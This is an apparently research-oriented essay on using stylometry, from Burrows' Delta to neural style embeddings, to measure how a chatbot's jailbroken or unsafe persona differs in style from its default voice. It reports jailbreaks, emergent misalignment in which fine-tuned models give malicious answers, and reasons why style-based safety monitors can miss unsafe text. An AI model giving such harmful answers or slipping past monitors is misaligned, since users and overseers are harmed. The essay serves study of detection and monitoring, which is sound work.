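# Measuring how far a language model's unsafe persona differs in writing style from its default voice

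## Default voices, unsafe personas and writing style

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Each has a default voice, the way it writes as its ordinary assistant character, which regular users soon learn to recognise. The same model can also write in an unsafe persona, a character or mode in which it gives harmful answers that it would refuse or redirect by default. The cause is often a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give harmful help its developers trained it to refuse.

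Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can test whether the unsafe persona also writes differently in its grammar and small words, as well as in its subject matter. The field developed around authorship attribution, which means inferring who wrote a text from its style. Applying it to a chatbot means treating two modes of one program as two authors. A stylistic gap between them might indicate that the model is easy to subvert, or it might help a monitor detect unsafe text. No published study seems to have applied the field's standard measure, Burrows' Delta (the mean absolute difference between two texts' standardised frequencies of common words), to default and jailbroken output from the same model, so any answer has to rely on related work.

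### Where the default voice comes from

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict an enormous body of text written by all sorts of people. The resulting base model can write in many voices, because continuing a forum thread well requires matching each participant's style. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually through instruction tuning, which teaches it to answer requests, and preference learning, which trains it to favour answers that people judge to be better.

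Most of the evidence suggests that models narrow to one voice during post-training. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, in genres ranging from podcasts to academic articles. They asked the models to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared the results with the human author's own continuation. The instruction-tuned models tended to write dense, noun-heavy prose. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("Smiling, she opened the door") at 5.3 times the human rate, and nominalisations, nouns such as "development" made from verbs or adjectives, at 2.1 times. The two base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates. A simple additive classifier distinguished the tuned models from people more than nine times in ten, but the base models only about 75 per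 cent of the time, although a more flexible classifier did better.

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, examined which training stage leads models to overuse certain words. They had base and tuned versions of models from six families finish 42,000 biomedical abstracts, and scored how much of each word's overuse appeared only after the base stage. The overused words included "suggest", "additionally" and "strategy". The results agreed with earlier work that links such overuse to preference learning.

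Part of the default voice predates post-training. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models, including base models, with human writing on 24 stylistic features. On average, 19.9 of the features differed by more than 10 per cent, and every model overused "However" at the start of a sentence. Ten per cent is a low threshold, though, and the count doesn't show how large each difference was. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base model gave the best overall match to human variation in English. Post-training seems to account for most of the change in a model's voice, but pre-training has already skewed it.

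Models from different developers have different default voices. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka applied Burrows' Delta to short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. A random tenth of the ChatGPT texts had a distance of 0.92 from the whole ChatGPT set and 1.49 from the Gemini set. For a tenth of the Gemini texts, the distances were 0.84 from the Gemini set and 1.45 from the ChatGPT set. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method separates the two chatbots, because each sample was part of the set it resembled and the word list included "glucose" and "sugar", which the chatbots use differently. But the gap is still wide for texts that shared a topic and a length.

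### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, offer one account of why post-training produces a coherent voice in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns in pre-training to simulate many characters, real, fictional and artificial, with their own goals, temperaments and writing styles, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. On this view, each training example serves as evidence about who the Assistant is, so the model in effect becomes more like a character who would give that reply to that request. The idea descends from an older picture of language models as simulators, which *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) recounts.

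If this is right, the default voice is a character's voice, and a character with different morals could well write differently. Some evidence from inside the models supports this view. The Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's internal activations that tracks how close the model is to its default character, also exists in base models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits, extracted early in pre-training, still steer the same traits in the finished assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters changed the Assistant's traits, although the stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant.

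Marks and colleagues say they do not know how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, or whether the underlying model might have something like aims of its own. Post-trained models contain some internal features that their base models lack, often connected with refusal, though in one study these made up under 1 per cent of features. Present methods may also detect inherited features more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence for the account look stronger than it is. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training could weaken the account, though they noticed no weakening during 2025.

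One of their experiments bears on style more directly than they suggest. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in the *user's* voice, in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The model wrote the outcome that led to the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and the outcome that led to the harmful task 1 per cent of the time. One explanation they consider is that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text the model writes. If preferences carry over, habits of phrasing may too, and an unsafe persona might then keep much of the default voice.

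### Four things that pass for an unsafe persona

The phrase covers at least four situations, and they give quite different reasons to expect a change in the writing.

One way to produce an unsafe persona is to prompt the model to play a harmful character. Playing a character includes talking like it, so the model's style will probably shift, but the character may well keep much of the Assistant's usual style. Reinhart and colleagues' tuned models kept their noun-heavy style even when explicitly told to match the text they were given. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that prompting reduced some of the differences from human writing only marginally.

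In plain compliance, the model provides the harmful material in its usual helpful character, so the text should read like any other answer. Marks and colleagues interpret attacks that use nonsensical input this way. In their view, the model is still simulating the Assistant "but doing so badly", much as a drunk author might make a story's character go astray. Comparing harmful instructions with refusals would still show a large difference in style, because refusals are short and apologetic and instructions are neither. The harmful instructions will look ordinary when compared with harmless ones.

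Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can change the character itself. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. The training answers were pure code without comments, so the model had no malicious prose to copy, and any new prose style would have to come with the new character. But fine-tuning also had a separate effect, as misaligned answers became more frequent when the questions called for a code-like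 format, close to the training data. Most answers to the selected questions were still acceptable, so a sample of everything the model wrote would mix acceptable and malicious text and make any difference in style harder to detect.

Finally, someone can remove a model's refusals without changing the rest of its behavior. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to stop refusing. The insecure-code models still refused most explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers elsewhere, while the models without refusals complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad pattern of malicious answers. Removing refusals doesn't require a new voice, so the default voice probably survives except where the model picked up the style of its training examples.

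### What small words reveal about an author

The classic demonstration that style can identify a writer used the Federalist papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. The authorship of twelve was disputed between Hamilton and Madison, and Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to settle it by counting words.

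Sentence length did not distinguish Hamilton from Madison, who averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. Words tied to a particular subject were misleading because their rate follows the topic. "War", for example, is absent from 23 of the 48 Hamilton papers in their sample but appears at least 14 times per 1,000 words in another. Function words did separate the two men. These are frequent grammatical words, such as "the", "of" and "but", whose use depends little on topic. Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times in 1,000 words, and Madison about once in 6,000.

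Few words are as decisive as "upon", so the method adds up many small pieces of evidence. Suppose, in Mosteller and Wallace's own illustration, that Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per 1,000 words and Madison 0.5 times, and that a disputed paper of 2,000 words has it four times. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a common model for rare events, the probability of four occurrences is 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison, which favours Madison by about 10 to 1. In general, a word that occurs *x* times in *w* thousand words adds

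*x* log(*μ*H / *μ*M) − *w*(*μ*H − *μ*M)

to the logarithm of the odds for Hamilton, where *μ*H and *μ*M are the two authors' rates. If the words are independent, their contributions simply sum. With 30 words, and a distribution that lets an author's rate vary from paper to paper, the evidence pointed to Madison in all twelve cases. After a discount for the method's known weaknesses, the least certain paper still stood at 80 to 1. To the surprise of Mosteller and Wallace, the commonest function words did the best work.

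Function words are usually said to help identify an author because writers cannot avoid them, hardly notice them and have little reason to vary them with the subject. Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, thinks this explanation is inadequate. Saying that function words are frequent and grammatical describes them but doesn't explain why their use differs between authors, and an unconscious habit need not be unique to one person. In edited prose, the choice of these words may not even be unconscious, since the writer has probably read every word many times.

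Grieve's alternative depends on register, the variety of language that suits a task, such as instructions or fiction, whoever writes it. Storytelling, for example, needs past tenses, and face-to-face conversation needs more pronouns. Grieve took 130 columns each by William Hague and Charles Moore, two British conservatives writing for the same newspaper, and analysed them twice, once by the frequencies of 50 function words and once by the grammatical features that linguists use to distinguish registers. Both analyses separated the two men, and their scores for individual columns correlated at −0.90 (the sign is arbitrary). Moore leaned towards narrative and Hague towards exposition. Grieve concludes that authors are distinguishable because each writes in a subtly different register. Two columnists are limited evidence for such a general claim, but the correlation is hard to dismiss.

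Authorial style is what stays characteristic of a writer when the task is the same, and register is what changes with the task. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models, noting that someone may write formally at work and casually with friends and remain a single persona. Style and register are especially easy to confuse in a chatbot because a change of persona so often brings a change of task. For example, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays by language models contained about 50 per cent fewer pronouns than essays by people. If the model speaks as a character, with an "I" and a "you", the count will probably rise sharply. But pronouns are among the words that Mosteller and Wallace singled out as "dangerously contextual", so this rise may be the weakest evidence of a different author, even though it is the most conspicuous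 change in the writing.

### Two hypotheses about the gap

One hypothesis is that a wider stylistic gap between a model's default voice and its unsafe persona predicts a higher attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. This could hold across models or across attacks on one model. The persona selection model makes the hypothesis somewhat plausible. If refusing and a particular way of phrasing things are both habits of the Assistant, an attack that draws the model away from the Assistant should weaken both. Plain compliance fits the hypothesis poorly, because an attack can then succeed every time with almost no change in style.

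The other hypothesis is that the further an unsafe persona's style is from the default voice, the more reliably a monitor that looks only at style can detect unsafe text. A common measure of this reliability is the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here an unsafe text) above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Neither hypothesis implies the other, because an attack success rate measures how often unsafe answers occur, whereas an AUC compares existing texts and does not depend on how many of them are unsafe. If a model complied with 5 of 100 harmful requests under one attack and 60 of 100 under another, each time in the same ranting voice, a style monitor would work equally well on both sets of answers. But the style distance would also be the same for both, so it could not be used to tell which attack was more dangerous.

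Conversely, distance can predict vulnerability very well but fail to separate unsafe answers from harmless role-play. Suppose that across ten attacks the success rate rises steadily with distance, but the model moves just as far from its default voice when someone asks for a sea shanty or a hard-boiled detective story. A monitor that flagged distant text would then flag the shanties along with the unsafe answers. Its AUC would be near 0.5 against harmless role-play, even if it were close to 1 against everyday assistant answers.

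## Function-word profiles and Burrows' Delta

Both hypotheses assume that the distance between two voices can be measured. Mosteller and Wallace's odds are awkward for this because they compare two possible authors of a single disputed text and require a probability model for every word. In the early 2000s John Burrows, who studied English Restoration verse, proposed a simpler measure. He took the 150 most frequent words in a collection of 25 poets and averaged how much two texts differed in their use of each word. Hoover's *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* describes an early trial on 32 long poems, half of them by poets outside the collection. Burrows named the right poet for 15 of the 16 poems by poets in the collection, and correctly judged 15 of the other 16 to be by outsiders.

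### The calculation

Delta needs a reference corpus, a collection of texts that shows how much the frequency of each word normally varies. The researcher lists the *n* most frequent words in the corpus, mostly function words, and counts them in the two texts being compared. Because the texts may differ in length, the researcher converts each count to a rate, such as occurrences per 1,000 words.

The next step is to standardise the rates. If *f* is a word's rate in one text, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of its rate across the reference corpus, the word's z-score in that text is

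*z* = (*f* − *μ*) / *σ*

A z-score of 1 means that the text uses the word one standard deviation more than average. Without this step "the", at around 50 occurrences per 1,000 words, would swamp a word like "upon", however revealing "upon" might be. Delta is then the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of texts *A* and *B*:

Δ(*A*, *B*) = (1/*n*) Σ |*zᵢ*(*A*) − *zᵢ*(*B*)|

Here is an invented example with only four words, in rates per 1,000.

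| Word | Reference mean | Standard deviation | Default voice | Unsafe persona | Default *z* | Unsafe *z* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 8 | 54 | 46 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| of | 24 | 5 | 27 | 20 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| I | 12 | 8 | 6 | 22 | −0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| you | 15 | 6 | 18 | 24 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The differences add up to 5.4, and dividing by four gives a Delta of 1.35. The two texts are therefore an average of 1.35 standard deviations apart across the four words.

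More than a third of the total comes from "I", which the unsafe persona uses nearly four times as often as the default voice. But a harmless diary that used "I" at the same rate would add the same 2.0. If the persona kept "the", "of" and "you" at their default rates, Delta would still be 0.5, purely because the model had switched from explaining something to talking about itself.

This is why stylometrists often drop personal pronouns from the list. In the example, dropping them leaves "the" and "of", and Delta falls to 1.2. The fall is small partly because "you", at 1.0, lowered the average; dropping only "I" would give 1.13.

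A single pronoun matters much less with a realistic word list, because a difference of 2.0 on one word out of 150 adds only about 0.013 to Delta. But first-person talk also raises the frequency of "me", "my", "am" and "I'm". Dropping the pronouns only partly corrects for this, since "am" remains, and it may also remove some real differences in style. It is probably safest to report Delta both with and without the pronouns.

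Hoover's test suggests that dropping pronouns helps. He took one third-person novel by each of 22 American authors and tried to attribute 20 more novels by authors from the same group. Removing personal pronouns made the attributions more accurate, even though he had kept only the narration, where "I" should seldom occur. Removing contractions made them less accurate, so the choice between "do not" and "don't" seems to help identify the author.

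### Why raw frequencies look alike

One shortcut is to skip the standardising and compute the cosine similarity of the raw rates. This measure treats each text's list of rates as an arrow and compares the directions of the two arrows. It multiplies the two texts' rates for each word, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

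The cosine between the two texts' raw rates in the example is 0.95. "The" alone accounts for 69 per cent of the sum of products, and both texts use it heavily, as nearly all English texts do. The default text and the reference average have a cosine of 0.99. A raw cosine of 0.95 between a model's default and jailbroken answers would therefore be no evidence that its style had stayed the same after the jailbreak.

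*Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) calls raw frequencies "generally ineffective" for attributing authorship, but they can still be informative when compared with a baseline. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (Iakovlev and Littvay, 2026) used three-character sequences instead of words to compare reports by analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Reports by the same analyst on different topics had an average cosine similarity of 0.83, against 0.72 for reports by different analysts on the same topic. The evidence of authorship is the difference of 0.11, because 0.72 on its own would look like a strong resemblance even though those reports have different authors.

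Cosine Delta applies the same formula to the z-scores and subtracts the result from 1, so that it runs from 0 to 2. In the example, the default text uses "the" and "of" more than average and "I" less, while the unsafe persona does the reverse. The cosine of the z-scores is −0.35 and Cosine Delta is 1.35. (That this matches Burrows' Delta is an accident.)

Both texts use "you" more than average, so the word makes them more alike under Cosine Delta, but it adds 1.0 to the total for Burrows' Delta. Cosine Delta therefore depends on the reference mean, which determines what counts as more than average. Stein and Argamon point out in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* that the mean cancels out in Burrows' Delta, because the difference between two z-scores is the difference between the rates divided by *σ*. For "the", (54 − 46) / 8 is 1.0 whatever the mean.

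Cosine Delta has usually done better in tests on novels. Pronin and Kazartsev grouped novels by 25 authors in each of English, French and German, and then attributed 639 Russian works by 89 authors. Cosine Delta was among the best methods throughout, and only a method they had devised themselves performed comparably.

### Ranks, probabilities and the words behind a distance

Pronin and Kazartsev propose two new measures. Both can start from each word's rate divided by *σ*, without subtracting the mean, which leaves no negative numbers. For Jensen–Shannon Delta, they rescale these values to add up to 1, like probabilities, and measure how far each text departs from the average of the two. If a word's share is *p* in one text and *q* in the other, and *m* is the average of the two shares, the word adds

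½ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

This measure did as well as Burrows' Delta or better on their corpora.

Rank-Turbulence Delta, an alternative to Cosine Delta, compares texts using only the frequency ranks of their words. A word that ranks *r*₁ in one text and *r*₂ in the other adds |1/*r*₁^α − 1/*r*₂^α|^(1/(α+1)), and a final rescaling puts the total between 0 and 1. Low values of α, which the researcher chooses, worked best. They give more weight to less frequent words, while high values concentrate the measure on the most common ones.

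All these measures are sums over words, so a researcher can list the words that contribute most to a distance. In the invented example, "I" accounts for 37 per cent of Burrows' Delta but about 70 per cent of Jensen–Shannon Delta, which increases sharply when a rare word becomes common. "I" adds nothing to Rank-Turbulence Delta because it ranks last of the four words in both texts, though in a longer list its increased frequency would raise its rank and add to the distance.

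Pronin and Kazartsev applied the breakdown to Tolstoy and Dostoevsky. When they made the word list slightly longer or shorter, the 30 words that contributed most stayed largely the same. Removing those words brought the two novelists closer together. Sequences of three to five words were easier to interpret. Tolstoy favoured phrases such as "years ago" and "in a frame of mind", while Dostoevsky favoured vaguer ones built on "some sort of" and "somehow". A similar list for a jailbroken model would show whether the gap from its default voice came from such habits or mostly from "I".

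### Choices that change the answer

A Delta of 1.35 means little by itself. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (Suddaby and Ross, 2026) tested the old theory that her husband, Percy, wrote the novel. With a list of 200 words, the novel's Delta was 0.642 from Mary Shelley's other works, 0.840 from those of her father, William Godwin, and 0.938 from Percy's prose. The gap between the two closest candidates was about 0.2, and a researcher's choices can easily change Delta by more than that.

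Changing the reference corpus is the most obvious way to change Delta without changing either text. In the worked example, the standard deviation of "I" is 8. If the corpus mixed manuals with diaries, it might be 16, which would lower the contribution of "I" to 1.0 and Delta to 1.1. If the corpus contained only a chatbot's everyday answers, where the frequency of "I" hardly varies, the standard deviation might be 2, which would raise the contribution to 8.0 and Delta to 2.85.

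Pronin and Kazartsev suggest limiting the reference corpus to the authors under comparison, or to one period or genre. This is sensible for novelists with many books each, but the corpus can become too narrow. If it held only the two texts being compared, each would lie exactly one standard deviation from the mean on every word they used at different rates, and Delta would be 2 for any pair of texts. A corpus of many separate answers avoids this. Even then, if half the corpus is default text and half unsafe, a wide gap between the voices raises *σ*, which makes Delta understate the gap.

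Delta also assumes that the texts are of one kind. Stein and Argamon show that choosing the author with the lowest Delta amounts to choosing the most probable author, provided that words vary independently and every author's word rates follow a similarly shaped Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked. They conclude that Delta suits only documents of the same well-defined type. Other studies support this. Suddaby and Ross left out Percy Shelley's essays because they were so unlike his novels that including them made attribution less accurate. In Iakovlev and Littvay's larger collection of congressional reports, some analysts' reports split into two or more clusters, most plausibly because the long and short reports followed different templates. Comparing a model's default recipes with its jailbroken rants would lead to the same problem.

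Even within one genre, Delta's accuracy depends on the choice of texts. In *Delta vs. N-Gram Tracing*, Proisl, Evert and colleagues drew 5,000 random samples from a collection of German novels, each with three novels by each of 25 authors. The accuracy of Cosine Delta ranged from about 80 to 100 per cent. When they kept the same 25 authors and varied only the novels, accuracy still varied by up to 15 percentage points. A good result on one set of jailbroken answers should therefore count for little.

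The length of the word list also affects the results. Burrows' method became less accurate when he cut the list from 150 words to 40. Proisl and colleagues used 3,000 words, which beat much shorter lists even on short texts, and Pronin and Kazartsev got their steadiest results from 500 to 2,000 words. But long lists include words that depend on the subject. This may do no harm in attributing novels, and may even help if novelists keep returning to the same subjects. It would be misleading in a comparison of harmless and harmful answers, because harmful requests have their own vocabulary, and a long list would measure what the user had asked for.

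Culling, which removes words that are too closely tied to particular texts, can limit the damage, but researchers use the term for different rules. Hoover removed any word that owed more than 70 per cent of its occurrences to a single text. He reports a dramatic improvement, and he attributed 19 of his 20 novels correctly only when he used this rule. Suddaby and Ross instead removed words that appeared in fewer than 70 per cent of the texts. If half of the texts in a corpus are in the default voice, their rule deletes every word that only the unsafe persona uses, including any that are part of its style. Hoover's rule would keep such a word if it was spread over several answers.

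Text length may be the hardest problem for chatbot answers, which are often short. At its reference rate of 12 per 1,000 words, "I" should appear 2.4 times in a 200-word answer. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, two such answers in exactly the same voice will differ on "I" by chance by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. At 5,000 words, the difference falls to about 0.2. Short texts therefore have a large Delta even when the style hasn't changed. If jailbroken answers were shorter than default ones, they would look more distant for that reason too. A researcher can estimate this noise by splitting one voice's texts in half and measuring the distance between the halves.

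Nobody has found a universal minimum sample length. In *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, Eder drew random samples of increasing size from 100 English novels and tried to identify the author of each. For many of the novels, such as Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, fewer than 2,000 words were enough, although Eder had earlier recommended at least 5,000. For others the accuracy never settled, and samples from Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* were attributed to the wrong author at every length. Shorter word lists required longer samples. Proisl and colleagues found that accuracy on English novels dropped when all the texts were under about 7,000 words, but that short texts were attributed much more accurately if the comparison texts were long.

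Hoover, replying online to Evans (2018) in *Question on sample size*, was less strict about length and reported good results on texts of 500 words and even fewer. He added that his own tests on the Federalist papers nearly always attributed number 55 to Hamilton. Mosteller and Wallace had attributed it to Madison.

Researchers who study chatbots have an advantage because they can generate as much text as they want. Fifty 200-word answers from each voice make a 10,000-word sample per voice, which is enough to measure how far apart the voices are. Combining answers doesn't help a monitor that has to classify one answer at a time.

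### Delta on text by language models

Several researchers have used Delta to compare language models with people. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, compared short stories of 150 to 500 words about somebody falling in love with an artificial human. Crowdworkers wrote 250 of them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80, and Llama 3 wrote 50, all from the same two prompts. O'Sullivan calculated Delta between every pair of stories using the 100 most frequent words, then joined the closest stories into a tree and plotted them on a two-dimensional map.

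Each model's stories clustered together, GPT-4's more tightly than GPT-3.5's, while the human stories spread out more widely. A few of GPT-3.5's stories landed among the human ones. O'Sullivan gives no accuracy figure, so it is unclear how reliably the method would classify a new story. Some of the difference in spread is to be expected, because the human stories came from many people, and a group of authors will vary more than one author does. The result relevant to personas is that Delta could group a model's stories when they were only a few hundred words long, at least when the prompt and genre stayed fixed.

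*GPT-3 vs. Delta* (2023) described an earlier and more demanding test than O'Sullivan's, although O'Sullivan believed that nobody had applied Delta to language models before. It used ten English authors as a reference and had GPT-3 imitate their styles. Stylometric methods could still distinguish the imitations from the authors' own writing. GPT-3 is now a very old model, and a current one might do better.

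Distinguishing a default voice from one unsafe persona should need less text than novels seem to require, because the difficulty of attribution depends heavily on the number of candidates, and here there are only two. Any given accuracy would also be less impressive, since guessing is right half the time between two candidates, compared with 4 per cent of the time among 25 authors, as in the tests by Proisl and colleagues.

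Fine-tuned models are a harder test because the new style comes from training, not just from an instruction. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025) used eleven sets of 500 Russian diary texts. Some sets were genuine, including one by the writer Mikhail Prishvin. For others, they gave four chatbots two of Prishvin's entries and asked for another, or fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on real diaries. They then grouped the texts by distance and scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement with the true groups and 1 for perfect agreement.

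Classic Delta on single words scored about 0.53, and Cosine Delta on trigrams (sequences of three) scored about 0.70. A neural classifier trained for the task scored only 0.28. So even training on a person's own diaries did not make the synthetic diaries indistinguishable from the real ones. This is some reason to expect traces of a model's usual style in a fine-tuned unsafe persona, although the study compared models with people, not two modes of one model.

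Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya also cite Schuster and colleagues, who warned in 2020 that stylometry can fail when a language model writes everything, including misinformation, in a uniform style. A model that simply complies with a harmful request likewise keeps its usual style, so Delta may well be close to its noise level.

### Two voices from one author

Novelists are a closer parallel to a model with two personas, because they also write in voices other than their own. Kovalev (2025) applied Delta to Mario Vargas Llosa's *The Storyteller*, which has a "European" part and a "Peruvian" part. The chapters of the two parts fell on different branches of the resulting tree, so Delta can evidently detect a change of voice within one book by one author.

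*Frankenstein* gave a different result. It has three narrators, Captain Walton, Victor Frankenstein and the creature, and Suddaby and Ross tested whether each had his own style. They used principal component analysis, which condenses many word rates into a few dimensions, and found that all three narrators were closer to the novel as a whole than any other book was. This evidence is weakened by the fact that each narrator's part is a large piece of the novel. Still, the creature and Walton, an Arctic explorer, have very little in common as characters, and their grammar does not seem to differ much.

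A stylistic gap between two voices can be hard to interpret. Iakovlev and Littvay compared speeches Donald Trump gave with and without a teleprompter during his 2016 campaign, and their methods distinguished the scripted speeches from the improvised ones. But staff help write the scripts, and reading aloud is a different task from improvising, so the gap reflects changes in both author and register. Iakovlev and Littvay could not tell one speechwriter from another within the scripted speeches.

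## Neural attribution: style embeddings, trained classifiers and prompted models

Burrows' Delta compares texts on a list of common words that the researcher chooses in advance. A neural network can instead learn from examples which features distinguish writers, and these may include punctuation, sentence structure and habits that researchers had not thought to count. But the researcher then no longer knows exactly what the measure responds to. Harmful and harmless answers usually differ in subject, and a network trained to tell texts apart will use the subject if it helps.

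### Learning style from authorship

A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a text. The network is trained to place texts by the same author close together. The individual numbers usually mean nothing. Researchers compare two texts by taking the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the same formula that Cosine Delta applies to z-scores.

Much recent work uses LUAR, which Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*. It takes a set of short documents by one person, such as 16 Reddit comments, and returns 512 numbers. The training method is contrastive learning, which pulls some pairs of texts together and pushes others apart. Each training step uses two sets of documents by each of 128 authors. For every set *i*, the network learns to maximise

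log [ exp(*s*(*i*, *p*)/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*s*(*i*, *k*)/*τ*) ]

Here *p* is the same author's other set, *s* is cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the other sets in the step, and *τ* is a constant of 0.01. The fraction approaches 1 when *p* is more similar to *i* than anyone else's writing is. Because *τ* is so small, slight differences in similarity change the fraction a lot. With a single rival author, similarities of 0.80 for *p* and 0.78 for the rival give a fraction of 0.88. The formula rewards the network for ranking the right author first, but it doesn't determine how similar two texts by one author should be. A LUAR score of 0.8 therefore means little until someone has measured the normal range of scores for that kind of text.

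LUAR's accuracy varies with the kind of text it is trained and tested on. The version trained on Reddit ranked the right author in its top eight 66 per cent of the time on new Reddit comments and 69 per cent of the time on Amazon reviews, but only 42 per cent of the time on fan fiction. A version trained on fan fiction did so 12 per cent of the time on Reddit. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute Reddit's advantage as training data to its size and variety of topics. All of these texts were written by people, so a chatbot's personas would be another new kind of text for LUAR.

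### Same author or same subject

People tend to write about the same things repeatedly, so a network can often match an author's texts by topic. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen measured this effect, called topic leakage, in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022). They trained a network on Reddit posts, drawing the different-author pairs at random, and tested whether it could tell if two posts had the same author. It reached an AUC of 0.79 when the different-author pairs in the test were also random. When the two posts in each of those pairs came from the same conversation, the AUC fell to 0.58, not far above guessing.

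To fix this, they took the different-author pairs from the same conversation during training too, so that the network could no longer use topic to tell authors apart. The new network scored 0.69 on same-conversation pairs and 0.71 on random ones. To see what it had learned, they clustered about 15,000 posts by their embeddings. One cluster consisted mostly of posts with no final punctuation, another contained most of the posts with "i" for "I", and the posts in a third used curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. These features help identify who wrote a Reddit post, but a chatbot's apostrophes may depend on the software that displays or saves its answers. A researcher who collected default and unsafe texts through different channels could therefore mistake a typographical difference for a change of voice.

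A shared conversation controls the topic only roughly. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that meant nearly the same thing but differed in one feature of style, such as active voice or contractions. They made 100 pairs for each of 40 features, then arranged the sentences in triplets. The anchor *a* and the positive example *p* share the feature but have different subjects, while the negative example *n* lacks the feature and in half the triplets is a paraphrase of the anchor. If *d* is the distance between two embeddings, the network minimises

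max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*)² − *d*(*a*, *n*)² + 0.1)

The triplet loss falls to zero once the negative example is further from the anchor than the positive one by the required margin. The final model, StyleDistance, was trained on an equal mixture of these triplets and the same-conversation triplets of Wegmann and colleagues.

LISA, an earlier model, is less accurate, but its scores are easier to interpret. In *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*, Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to describe the style of 10,000 Reddit posts, then trained a smaller network on the descriptions. LISA gives a text 768 scores between 0 and 1, each for a statement such as "The author is using an emoji". A researcher could therefore see which traits changed between two voices, but in a check of 2,000 scores, about 10 per cent were plainly wrong and another 6 per cent reflected spurious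 associations. For example, excited text tended to score high for using two exclamation marks, whether or not it contained them.

### How the embeddings compare

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering 40 models and 96 datasets. No embedding was best at everything, and the ranking depended heavily on whether topic could help with the task. The last three columns of the table below come from *STEB*. The first column comes from Patel and colleagues, who used a harder test devised by Wegmann's group. In that test, the embedding has to place an anchor sentence closer to a sentence with the same style but different content than to a paraphrase in another style.

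| Embedding | Style preferred to content (accuracy) | Same author? Topic helps (AUC) | Same author? Topic doesn't help (AUC) | Finding an author's other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Wegmann's | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| StyleDistance | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| LISA | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The last column averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct text, so 1 is perfect. LUAR is by far the best at finding an author's other texts, where topic and authorship often go together. When topic doesn't help, it loses its lead but doesn't fall far behind. None of the four does well there, and in the first column all of them score below the 0.5 expected from guessing. That test is extreme, since a paraphrase shares most of its words with the anchor, but it shows how strongly content can outweigh style in an embedding.

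Other evidence is more favorable to LUAR. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, trained versions of it on text with the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs hidden, nearly half of the words. In most tests, these versions identified authors only slightly less well than a version trained on complete text, so style alone is evidently enough to train a good network. The ordinary LUAR may still use topic, because its training didn't require it to ignore topic. Wang and colleagues think even their masked versions retain some information about content. They also used 16 comments or paragraphs at a time, whereas the style-against-content test uses single sentences, which may be too short to show an author's habits.

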